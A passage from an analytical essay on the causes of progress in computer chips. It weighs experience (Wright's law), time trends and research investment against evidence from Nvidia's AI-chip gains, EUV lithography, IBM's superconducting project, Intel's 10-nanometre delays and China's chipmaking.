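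This supports an important part of the technique account, because it traces the unusual speed of progress in chips to the physical properties of the transistor. It also fits the slowdown after 2005. Basnet and Magee count waste heat among the interactions that make a design harder to improve, and heat became a limit shared by all the transistors on a chip. But their model also depends on a continuing supply of inventions, and somebody has to pay the inventors. Time in the model is a convenient measure of how many ideas have accumulated and has no effect of its own.

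### Why both curves fit the same data

The production-experience and time accounts survive side by side because they usually make the same predictions. The technology analyst Devendra Sahal explained why in 1979. Suppose that costs fall exponentially with time, at a rate *m*, while cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *r*:

*C* = *C*₀ × e^(−*mt*) and *Z* = *Z*₀ × e^(*rt*).

The second equation gives the time as *t* = ln(*Z*/*Z*₀)/*r*. Putting that into the first gives

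*C* = *C*₀ × (*Z*/*Z*₀)^(−*m*/*r*),

which is Wright's law with *b* = *m*/*r*. Any product with two exponential trends will therefore appear to obey Wright's law, whether or not anybody learned from making it.

In the example below, the cost of a part halves every two years while cumulative production doubles every year. One forecaster concludes that time halves the cost every two years, and another that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 29%, since *b* is 0.5. Both rules fit the first six years perfectly. Their predictions differ only after year 6, when the factory's output levels off at 32 million a year.

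| Year | Parts made so far | Cost predicted by time | Cost predicted by Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | 4 million | $50 | $50 |
| 4 | 16 million | $25 | $25 |
| 6 | 64 million | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| 8 | 128 million | $6.25 | $8.84 |
| 10 | 192 million | $3.13 | $7.22 |

Real products come close to this identity. The table below uses Lafond and colleagues' estimates, which they express as yearly changes in natural logarithms.

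| Product | Yearly fall in log cost (*m*) | Yearly rise in log cumulative production (*r*) | *m*/*r* | *b* estimated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Cumulative production tends to follow a smooth curve even when a factory's output rises and falls, because one year's output is a small part of the total. This smoothing removes most of the variation that could distinguish the effect of experience from the effect of time. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximate rule showing that, for a product whose output grows by about 10% a year, growth in cumulative production varies only about a fifth as much as growth in output.

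The effect of research spending is hard to isolate for the same reason. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort on chips doubled about every ten years. In that time, at the rate in the table, the cost of a transistor fell about 160-fold. A graph of cost against research effort would therefore also show a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, and a careless reader could credit each doubling of effort with a 160-fold saving. Anything else that grew at a steady rate would fit as well. When experience, research and time all rise together, changing how much of the fall in cost a statistical model attributes to each barely reduces the model's accuracy.

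Experience may be a proxy for research, because companies that expect to make more of a product have more reason to pay for research on it. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a study of a chemical manufacturer in which costs followed experience most closely for products that had their own research projects.

Nordhaus argued in a 2014 paper that causation can also run from cost to production, because cheaper products attract more buyers. In a hypothetical case, practice has no effect on costs, which fall by 26% a year for other reasons. Demand would grow by 35% a year at constant prices, and a 1% price cut adds about 1% to sales. Sales would then grow by about 82% a year, and an analyst would measure a learning effect of a 29% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production, even though no learning effect existed.

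### Attempts to separate experience from time

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tried to choose between the accounts by testing their forecasts. They collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including transistors and DRAM, spanning 10 to 39 years. For each year in the record, they fitted several formulas to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

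Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but an exponential trend in time was nearly as good. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the formulas. A formula that used only the current year's production did worse in the short term, which suggests that accumulated experience contains some information that the scale of production does not. A formula that combined experience and time fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison, as one would expect if the two influences were indistinguishable in the data.

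They acknowledge that their database has too few cases in which production did not grow exponentially, which are the cases that could settle the matter. They also expect Wright's law to do better over longer periods, because other work had shown information technology improving faster than exponentially.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 products. Their Wright's law forecasts used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have, yet were only slightly better than forecasts from the time trend. For transistors, the cost in a typical year differed from what the fitted rate implied by a factor of 1.25 under Wright's law and 1.27 under the time trend.

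For someone who expects production to keep growing as before, time is therefore the simpler basis for a forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model costs in 53 technologies as a random walk with a steady downward drift. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error, measured in log cost, is

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*),

where *K* is the size of a typical yearly surprise, τ (tau) is the number of years ahead, and *m* here is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. For transistors *K* is 0.24 and there are 37 such changes. A ten-year forecast would be a 145-fold fall in cost, with about a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between 60-fold and 340-fold. The model is useful for stating how uncertain a trend is, but it offers no guidance on what would happen if spending or production suddenly changed.

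In an informal comparison, a commenter on an online forum plotted progress in chips up to 2010 against calendar years, the industry's yearly revenue and investment, and its cumulative investment. Calendar years fit best, slightly ahead of cumulative investment, while yearly revenue and investment fit clearly worse. An AI system produced the graphs, and nobody has published the data for others to check. Even if the result is right, the slightly better fit for years than for cumulative investment is weak evidence, because both rose smoothly. The commenter guessed that cumulative investment would fit better after 2010, but only because companies invested less once Moore's law was failing.

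Wartime production provides a much better test. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American military manufacturing in the Second World War, when military needs largely determined what factories made. Lower costs therefore raised demand less than usual, and output rose steeply, levelled off and fell. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour hours per car continued to fall.

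They used three sets of data: monthly labour per unit for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late costs for 523 products; and indices of contract prices. In the labour data, a simple comparison with experience alone gave a 20% saving per doubling of experience, the same as Wright's original figure. When they compared month-to-month changes and allowed for a time trend, the saving fell to 14%. Labour per unit dropped by 6.6% a month on average, and they attributed about 2.2 points of that, or a third, to time and the rest to experience. Time accounted for 60% of the decline in product costs and 54% of the decline in contract prices.

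Experience and time therefore mattered about equally, and the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), repeats this conclusion. The result for labour held up well under other assumptions, but the one for contract prices was less robust, since the effect of experience disappeared when each category could have its own time trend.

The meaning of "experience" in these results is less clear. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no monthly figures for research on each product, and they warn that they may therefore have overestimated the effects of both experience and time. Gains from new machinery can also be mistaken for gains from experience. They cite a study of the Liberty cargo ships, long a standard example of learning by practice, which found that most of the improvement in labour productivity came from additional capital. Part of the wartime learning effect may therefore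 be due to investment.

The comparison between wartime factories and fabs is also limited because the factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, which gives workers the best opportunity to learn by repetition. Chipmakers have made most of their long-run gains by replacing one design and process with another.

Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 cases in which a technology's cost and performance improved significantly with no commercial output. Wright's law cannot explain these gains, because cumulative production was not growing. Funk and Magee attribute them to deliberate research that created new materials, changed manufacturing processes and made features smaller. Progress can therefore happen without production experience, though these cases do not show how much experience adds once production begins.

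## Where the gains came from after Dennard scaling ended

Smooth trends alone cannot show which of the possible causes drove progress, but a sudden change in one cause can. After about 2005, engineers could no longer lower a transistor's voltage with each shrink, and smaller transistors were no longer much faster. If shrinking was the main cause of growth in computing performance, growth should have slowed after that, and by most measures it did. The main exception is the performance per dollar of AI chips. Nvidia, which sells most of them, has published a breakdown of where its gains came from.

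### What slowed, and by how much

Growth in clock speed slowed most abruptly, from about 30% a year between 1971 and the early 2000s to about 5% a year over the next two decades.

In *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, Zhang (2022) calculates how much clock speed contributed to performance. Before 2005, Dennard scaling raised clock speed by about 40% with each generation of chips. Doubling the number of transistors added another 41%, based on a common rule of thumb that a single processor's performance grows with the square root of its transistor count. Together, the two gains doubled performance every generation and increased it a thousandfold over twenty years. After 2005, a single processor gained little more than the improvement from additional transistors.

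In *The Future of GPU Computing*, Dally (2009) told programmers that the performance of a single stream of instructions was no longer growing, and that they would have to divide their work among many processors running at once. Dally is chief scientist at Nvidia, whose GPUs are built to work this way. Many programs don't divide well. If a program has to do a tenth of its work in strict order, it can never run more than ten times as fast, however many processors it has. But multiplying large matrices, which is most of the work in a neural network, can be divided almost perfectly.

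Transistor density kept growing, but more slowly. Zhang puts the doubling time at more than three years, up from two. Nvidia's chips show a similar slowdown. In a 2026 talk, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally said that the spacing between wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three between the 28-nanometre process Nvidia used in 2012 and the 4-nanometre process of its Blackwell chips, released in 2024. That allows at most nine times as many transistors in the same area, or a doubling about every 3.8 years at best.

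The cost of a transistor changed even more. It fell by 20% to 30% a year in the classic era, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. Or-Bach reports that Milind Shah of Google told a 2023 conference that the cost has been flat since the 28-nanometre process. Or-Bach predicted this in 2014 and runs a company that promotes stacked chips as the alternative to shrinking, so he has an interest in the claim. But the date agrees with International Business Strategies' estimate that the decline ended in 2011. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) uses a proprietary model to estimate that the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip rises from about $5.40 on TSMC's 5-nanometre process to about $11 on its coming A16 process. He trusts the direction more than the exact figures.

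Gains in energy efficiency slowed less. Jonathan Koomey originally estimated that the number of computations per joule doubled every 1.57 years, a trend now called Koomey's law. According to *Sustainable Computing* (2022), a revised analysis found that the doubling time lengthened to 2.6 years from 2000 onwards, partly because Dennard scaling ended. Over ten years, efficiency grows about 83-fold at the first rate and about 14-fold at the second. Zhang warns that the original estimate had only about 20 data points for the three decades after 1980.

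Supercomputer data support the slower figure. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient supercomputer on the Green500 ranking went from 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 2.6 years. Progress was faster for a few years after 2019, when more machines with GPUs reached the top of the ranking.

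The total speed of the largest supercomputers also began to grow more slowly in 2008. *Green HPC* (2024) describes two explanations. The people who compile the main supercomputer ranking linked the slowdown to slower growth in the number of components, which would mean it depended partly on how much hardware buyers paid for. Another study attributed it to the end of Dennard scaling.

Grace (2017) estimated operations per dollar by comparing prices with the theoretical performance of GPUs and with processors' results on a standard test. On these measures, computing was getting ten times cheaper about every twelve years, compared with about every four years before. Grace found the price data full of contradictions and called the result tentative. Thompson and Spanuth also found a slowdown, though a steeper one, for universal processors.

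| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 2.6 years | about 15 years |
| Transistor density | 2 years | 3 to 4 years |
| Transistors per dollar | 2 to 3 years | little or no growth since about 2012 |
| Operations per joule | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Operations per dollar (Grace) | 1.2 years | 3.6 years |

### How Nvidia made one chip a thousand times faster

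While these measures slowed, the speed of Nvidia's chips on AI tasks doubled about every year. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compared the K20X of 2012, which could do 3.94 trillion operations a second, with the H100, which could do 4,000 trillion, and divided the thousandfold gain into four factors. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the Blackwell B200, which could do 20,000 trillion, and added a fifth factor for the B200's larger size.

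The table gives each factor's share of the gain, measured in logarithms. In the first comparison, for example, the manufacturing process's share is ln 2.5 / ln 1,000 = 0.92 / 6.91, or 13%.

| Source of gain | K20X to H100 (ten years) | Share | K20X to B200 (twelve years) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
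| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Larger chip | – | – | 2 | 8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 4,800 | 100% |

**Number formats.** The K20X did its arithmetic on 32-bit numbers because Nvidia had designed it for graphics and scientific computing. Neural networks turned out to work almost as well with much less precise numbers. Multiplying two numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the energy required grows with the square of the number of bits. Dally's figures support this. Multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2, about a sixteenth as much.

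The B200 does only twice as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones, though the step from 8 bits to 4 should have brought another factor of four. One likely reason is that the energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its bits. Four bits can represent just 16 different values. Nvidia compensates by attaching an 8-bit scale factor to each group of 16 numbers, which brings the true size to 4.5 bits per number. It also clips rare large values so that the available values are closer together where most of the network's numbers lie. Dally said that the clipping makes four bits almost as good as six.

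**Complex instructions.** Before a chip does any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. This overhead takes about 30 picojoules, whether the instruction calls for one multiplication or many. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to a third, and it marketed the circuits that do this as "tensor cores". The last column below shows the total energy divided by the number of operations.

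| Instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four multiplications and additions | 8 | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| Four-by-four matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

The energy per operation falls about 14-fold, close to the 12.5 that Dally credits to these instructions.

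**Sparsity.** Many of the weights in a trained network (the numbers it multiplies its inputs by) are so close to zero that engineers can remove them without losing accuracy. Dally and a colleague published this result in 2015, but Dally then spent four or five years trying to make chips benefit from it, because randomly scattered zeros disrupt the regular flow of numbers through the hardware. The solution was to force exactly two of every four weights to zero and retrain the network to compensate. The chip then skips the zeros, so it needs only half as many operations.

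Dally credits the move from a 28-nanometre to a 4-nanometre manufacturing process with a threefold gain in performance per watt, or just under 10% a year. That is less than the sevenfold improvement the node names suggest.

Some of the gain came from making the chip larger. Nvidia's B200 consists of two dies, each as large as a lithography machine can print at once. Dally admits that counting them as one chip is "kind of" cheating and that a 2,500-fold gain over twelve years is the fairer figure.

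### What the breakdown leaves out

Not every user got the full thousandfold gain in peak operations. Dally's chart shows a 32-fold improvement between the V100 of 2017 and the H100, but someone who used 16-bit numbers on both chips and did not use sparsity would have seen an eightfold improvement, from 125 trillion operations a second to 1,000 trillion. Excluding number formats and sparsity, the ten-year gain is 12.5 × 2.5, or about 31-fold, which is a doubling every two years. The gains from number formats and sparsity help AI developers, whose networks tolerate rough arithmetic, but are worth little to a scientist whose simulation needs 32 or 64 bits.

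A chip can also fall short of its peak speed. When a language model generates text for one user, the chip has to read every weight from memory for each new token (a word or part of a word) and uses each weight only once per read. Extra arithmetic circuits sit idle waiting for data.

The breakdown omits software, which has the opposite effect. In an industry-run test of training speed, Nvidia's H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, had been when Nvidia first entered that chip two and a half years earlier. Over that period, better software made the A100 itself up to 2.5 times as fast. Because the two gains multiply, software contributed roughly as much as the new chip.

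The list also omits extra electricity. Dally says energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the twelve years, a quarter of the gain in speed. A B200 must therefore draw about four times as much power as a K20X, and doubling the silicon explains only part of that increase.

The breakdown may understate the contribution of transistor shrinking, which is the most serious problem for the argument about causes. Performance per watt measures how much better each transistor became, but not the extra circuits that a denser chip can hold. MUFG's *Huang's Law Replaces Moore's Law Using Software on a Chip* (2026) reports that a Blackwell chip has more than 200 billion transistors. If density has risen ninefold since 2012, the same design in the old process would have filled about 18 full-size dice instead of two. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) describes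 specialization as a way to use these extra transistors.

Lower precision also frees up chip area without shrinking the transistors. In one 45-nanometre process, a circuit that multiplies 32-bit floating-point numbers takes up 27 times the area of one that multiplies 8-bit integers. So the extra arithmetic units came partly from denser transistors and partly from simpler circuits, and there is no unique way to divide the credit. A generous upper estimate credits shrinking with the entire gain from complex instructions, on the assumption that they would have brought nothing without denser chips. This raises shrinking's share of the ten-year improvement from 13% to 50%.

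### Which of the gains can repeat

Transistors kept shrinking for half a century because each reduction left room for another. Most of Nvidia's methods don't leave room for repeated gains in this way. The overhead of fetching and decoding instructions is down to about 11% of the energy spent on arithmetic, so eliminating it would save only a tenth of the total. Nvidia can join more dice together, but each one adds to the cost and power consumption. Sparsity might double performance again if networks still work with three of every four weights removed. Dally expects diminishing returns from the manufacturing process.

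Gains from specialized chips may also shrink if the number of usable transistors stops growing. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) summarizes Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument that much of a specialized chip's benefit comes from arranging a fixed number of transistors to suit one problem. Without more transistors, each rearrangement gains less than the last, and designers reach what Fuchs and Wentzlaff call an "accelerator wall".

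Shorter number formats brought the largest gain and have the clearest limit. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. According to The Next Platform, Dally once expected the trend to stop near four bits because accuracy suffers below that. In Singapore he said designers could go "quite a bit less than four bits", though he conceded the easy gains were gone.

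Research on the question is divided. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) fitted formulas to models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, trained at different precisions. Below four bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to keep improving at the same rate, which would cancel much of the saving. *QuEST* (2025) used a better training method and also found four bits close to the best choice for large models. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that at low precision, adding training data eventually makes a model worse, though larger models can absorb more data before this happens.

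The main evidence against the earlier pessimism about very low precision is *ParetoQ* (2025), which tuned the training method separately for each number of bits. It found that models with two or three bits per weight, or with weights limited to three possible values, often did better for their size than four-bit models. Only models with one-bit weights lost a lot of accuracy. The pessimism may therefore be partly due to training methods that had not yet been adapted to very low precision. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical analysis, likewise concludes that low precision need not set a minimum level of error, as long as the model and its training grow together. However, errors can fall more slowly as computing power increases, depending on where in the calculation the rounding happens.

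If two-bit numbers prove practical, the gain would be a factor of two to four, which equals only one or two of the yearly doublings Nvidia achieved in the decade ending with the H100.

Energy efficiency has more room to improve. Dally's researchers built a small test chip that performs 95.6 trillion operations per joule, about ten times as many as the H100. It reaches that figure with 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, and at its lowest voltage, which makes it run slowly. A company that ran its chips this way would save electricity but need more chips to do the same work at the same speed.

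### From chips to dollars

An AI developer with a fixed budget cares about performance per dollar, which has grown much less than speed. In Dally's figures, the B200 is more than 900 times as fast as the P100 of 2016. By Epoch AI's measure, the newer GB300 is about 200 times as fast as the P100, but it also costs more, so its performance per dollar is 37 times as high.

The two measures of speed differ mainly in how they treat number formats. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 4-bit operations twice as fast as 8-bit ones gets the same score for both, so the B200's newest format does not raise its score. This makes Epoch AI's measure a stricter test of whether hardware is still improving.

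Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, it added up the performance of all units sold across 24 kinds of chip and divided the total by what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars. This average rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second per dollar to 1.4 trillion. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling time between 1.4 and 2.3 years.

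Growth was uneven. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar improved by only about 6% a year, because most of the money went to the H100 and closely related chips. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips, which took 79% of spending by the end of 2025. The estimate would be weak evidence of a trend by itself, because it depends so heavily on one change of generation, but a 37-fold gain from the P100 in 2016 to the GB300 in 2025 also works out at 49% a year. That comparison uses only two chips, but it covers nine years and several generations.

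Prices also reflect how much profit the seller takes. The table gives performance per dollar in late 2025 relative to the H100.

| Chip | Designer | Performance per dollar | Price used |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.0 | Sale price |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 1.8 | Sale price |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2.3 | Sale price |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.4 | Amazon's cost of procurement |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.9 | Google's cost of procurement |

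Google's chip looks two and a half times as good as the GB300, but profit margins could account for the whole difference. Bajarin puts gross margins on GPUs in the mid-70 percent range. At a 75% margin, a chip that costs $1 to make sells for $4, so a GB300 priced at cost would score about 9.

A constant profit margin lowers performance per dollar but does not affect its growth, while a changing margin can look like technical progress. If Nvidia's margin fell from 75% to 50%, its prices would halve and its chips' performance per dollar would double without any new engineering. The data already include a small effect of this kind. The H100 became 25% better value between early 2023 and late 2025, although the chip did not change, because its estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while other prices rose.

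### How the four accounts fare

The view that performance improves at a steady yearly rate fits the evidence worst. The rate of improvement changed for every measure in the first table, and the doubling time for operations per joule rose from 1.57 years to 2.6. Zhang tries to save the idea with a curve that slows gradually, but it slows too little. In his formula, the logarithm of density grows in proportion to *x*/ln *x*, where *x* is the number of years since 1943. If density doubled every two years in 1975, the formula gives a doubling time of about 2.3 years in 2025, but Zhang himself reports more than three.

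Chipmakers have made far more transistors since 2012 than in all the years before. Wright's law, which holds that costs fall as producers gain experience, would therefore predict a large fall in the cost per transistor. According to figures from Google and International Business Strategies, that cost did not fall at the leading edge. Experience may still have lowered some costs while more expensive equipment raised others, but in that case experience alone does not determine what a transistor costs.

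The technique account correctly predicts that ordinary processors would improve more slowly in clock speed, density and cost per transistor as shrinking became harder or less rewarding. It is wrong about AI chips because of its premise that no other method offers gains as large and as repeatable as shrinking. New number formats and complex instructions together brought a 200-fold gain in ten years, far more than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would have given. But these gains do not seem to be repeatable, so the account's long-term forecast still stands even though its timing was wrong.

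Nvidia's moves from one method to another fit the investment account. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, Merritt reports Dally's view that each new processor now requires new inventions, whereas a generation ago engineers could rely on the physics of smaller chips. Dally, who leads more than 300 researchers, estimates that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. Demand from AI developers paid for that work. But the engineers also had an unusually favourable problem, since neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication and tolerate very low-precision numbers. Nvidia's record does not show how much the same money would have achieved if neural networks had needed 32-bit arithmetic.

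## Whether money buys progress when the technique is missing

Nvidia had both money and methods that worked. Of several other chip projects that did not, some had funding but no working method, and others had a working method that the company could not afford.

### IBM's superconducting computer

In 1964 IBM began investigating computers built from superconducting switches called Josephson junctions, according to *Josephson computer technology*, an article in Physics Today. A superconductor loses all electrical resistance when it is cold enough. Each junction had two crossed superconducting strips with a very thin insulator between them. Pairs of electrons pass through the insulator without resistance until the current exceeds a limit, after which the junction has resistance. Those two states can represent a zero and a one. By 1966 Juri Matisoo at IBM had made a junction that switched in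 less than a billionth of a second.

According to the historian Mody (2016), the US National Security Agency wanted a computer fast enough to break Soviet codes, and from late 1972 it paid about a quarter of the programme's costs. The programme peaked in the early 1980s at around 125 people and $20 million a year, and cost roughly $250 million in total at 2016 prices.

In 1980 IBM asked a team to compare Josephson junctions with silicon. The team estimated that a Josephson chip could someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip using the same power. Silicon would close that gap in three to five years if its speed kept doubling every two years. The junctions also sometimes failed to reset at the end of a clock cycle. Twelve of the fifteen members of a task force voted to cancel the project.

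Joseph Logue, an IBM engineer who voted against, thought the programme was so badly managed that nobody could tell whether the management or the technology was at fault. IBM gave him two years to find out, and he concentrated on manufacturing. A second study then found that fixing the resetting problem would make the chips slower, and that the memory cells probably could not shrink much further. IBM cancelled the programme on 23 September 1983.

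Bad management is unlikely to be the main reason the project failed, because the Japanese government funded its own Josephson programme from 1981 to 1989 and reached the same conclusion. But both programmes were competing with silicon, which was improving faster than expected. The 1980 team found that engineers had shrunk silicon circuits without the severe heat problems once feared. If silicon had stalled in 1975, a threefold advantage might have been worth having. The funding did not make superconducting chips beat silicon, but that is a harder test than making them useful.

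### The search for a new switch

Twenty years later, the chip industry expected progress in silicon to stall. In 2003 four researchers who worked on the industry's roadmap calculated that any switch that works by moving electric charge would run into much the same heat limit as the silicon transistor. Their result ruled out most of the alternatives that governments had been funding since the 1990s.

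As Khan (2017) recounts in *Scaling Moore's Wall*, a doctoral dissertation, American chipmakers responded with the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative. It aimed to find, by 2020, a switch that represented information in some other way, such as by an electron's spin, a magnetic property. Paolo Gargini, then at Intel, had proposed a research institute with a budget of $600 million a year, mostly from the government. The industry association chose a much cheaper network of university centres. From 2007 a federal agency contributed $2.75 million a year and each member company about $1 million. State governments, universities and the National Science Foundation added more.

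For the first couple of years of funding, academics kept proposing new versions of the ordinary transistor because they did not believe chip companies wanted anything else. In 2009 the programme began comparing the proposed switches by how much energy and time each would need for the same calculation. Intel researchers later found that the wires between the new switches would account for most of that energy and time, so a better switch alone would not have been enough. By the end of 2017 nobody had found a successor, and the leading chips of 2026 still use silicon transistors.

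Khan cites an official review that put all federal spending on nanoelectronics at an average of $90 million a year from 2011 to 2015. That is 15% of what Gargini had proposed for one institute. Advocates of the investment account can fairly reply that the industry never spent heavily on the problem. More money could not have removed the heat limit on switches that move charge, but it could have paid for testing more alternatives.

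### Intel's 10-nanometre process

Intel's 10-nanometre process was delayed even though the company spent heavily on research. Intel planned to introduce the process in 2016 but did not ship 10-nanometre processors in large numbers until 2019. Its research budget was between $12 billion and $14 billion in each year from 2015 to 2018.

Intel had aimed to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as its previous process, when a normal step was a factor of two. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) was not ready, so its engineers had to print the finest patterns in four or more separate steps. Each extra step could add defects that ruined the chip, and too few chips worked. Brian Krzanich, Intel's chief executive, admitted to investors in April 2018 that the company had attempted too much at once.

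That same month TSMC began mass production of a process with nearly the same density, which it called 7 nanometres, also without EUV. TSMC's research budget for 2018 was about $2.9 billion. Intel's budget also covered processor design, which TSMC does not do, so the difference in spending on manufacturing research was smaller than the difference between these totals.

A workable technique therefore existed, and Intel had chosen a harder version of it. Intel could not quickly reverse that choice by spending more, because engineers have to run wafers through hundreds of steps over several months to learn whether a change has worked. The delay is weak evidence about the industry's limits, because another company reached that density on time.

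### GlobalFoundries leaves the leading edge

On 27 August 2018 GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, stopped work on its own 7-nanometre process and decided to keep selling chips made on its 14- and 12-nanometre processes. Its chief technologist said the reasons were commercial, not technical. The company had already installed EUV machines at its fab in New York State.

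GlobalFoundries had sales of about $6 billion in 2018, against $34 billion at TSMC. If a new process cost $3 billion to develop, it would have taken half of GlobalFoundries' annual sales and 9% of TSMC's. Rising costs had already driven all but four companies from the leading edge, and GlobalFoundries' exit left only Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

Transistors kept shrinking after GlobalFoundries left the leading edge. AMD, its most important customer for advanced chips, moved its orders to TSMC, which helped pay for TSMC's next process. Lack of money ended progress at GlobalFoundries, while the industry's investment became concentrated in fewer companies. Nobody has yet seen what happens when the last company at the leading edge can't afford to develop the next process.

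Money also seems to have been scarce for new entrants. Khan reports that only 36 semiconductor companies received venture capital from 2007 to 2011, compared with 44 in 2003 alone.

### Thirty-three years of EUV

Before EUV, the most advanced lithography machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer lines in one exposure. Hiroo Kinoshita, at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first images with light of nearly this wavelength in 1986. Chipmakers did not use EUV in volume production until about 2019.

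Most of the delay came because it was hard to get enough light onto the wafer. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, polished to within a fraction of a nanometre, and still reflects only about 70% of the light. After eleven reflections, about 2% is left (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02).

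The light source therefore has to be extremely bright. In the design that finally worked, a generator releases 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and a laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet and the second turns it into a plasma that emits EUV light. To print more than 100 wafers an hour, chipmakers needed a source of about 250 watts. In 2012 sources produced around 10 watts, enough for perhaps five wafers an hour. They reached 250 watts in 2017.

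NTT and Bell Labs funded some of the early work on this technique, and American taxpayers funded more of it at national laboratories. The effort probably came closest to ending in 1996, when the US Department of Energy stopped paying for it. Intel then organized a group of chipmakers that put in about $250 million to keep the laboratories' teams together. The Dutch company ASML, which later joined the group, turned the research into a machine. Khan notes that further public funding in the United States drew political criticism because the money would have gone to foreign suppliers.

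In 2012, when the EUV light source was still about 25 times too weak, ASML's three largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, together contributed €1.4 billion to its research and bought 23% of its shares for a further €3.9 billion. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, while its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on the technology.

EUV is the best example for the investment account, since companies kept funding it for decades until it worked. But they were funding a known method. Researchers had shown in the 1980s that the optics could form an image, and most of what remained was a shortfall that engineers could measure and reduce. The search for a new switch had no such starting point. Chipmakers could also wait for EUV because multiple exposures with the older light, though more expensive, kept transistors shrinking in the meantime.

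### China's chips without EUV

China has plenty of money for chips but cannot buy the main tool, ASML's EUV lithography machine. Its national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, nearly $100 billion in all, and local governments have added to this. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to ship any EUV machines to China.

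The chipmaker SMIC has nevertheless gone further than many people expected, by using older machines and multiple exposures. Epoch AI compared Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, with Nvidia in 2026. SMIC makes Huawei's chips and TSMC makes Nvidia's. The prices in the table are approximate, and Huawei's is assumed.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre, newest process | 113 million | 224 million |
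| 4-bit operations per second, leading chip | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |
| Price of that chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Measured in H100-equivalents, each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. A dollar spent on Nvidia's chip buys about 3.4 times as many operations per second as a dollar spent on Huawei's. The gap in manufacturing cost is probably wider, because Nvidia's price includes a large profit. But the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth matters more than operations per second when a language model is generating text.

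SMIC does not publish its yields. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes them as poor and attributes this to the immaturity of the process, export controls and the large size of AI chips. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of size with an example in which 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work.

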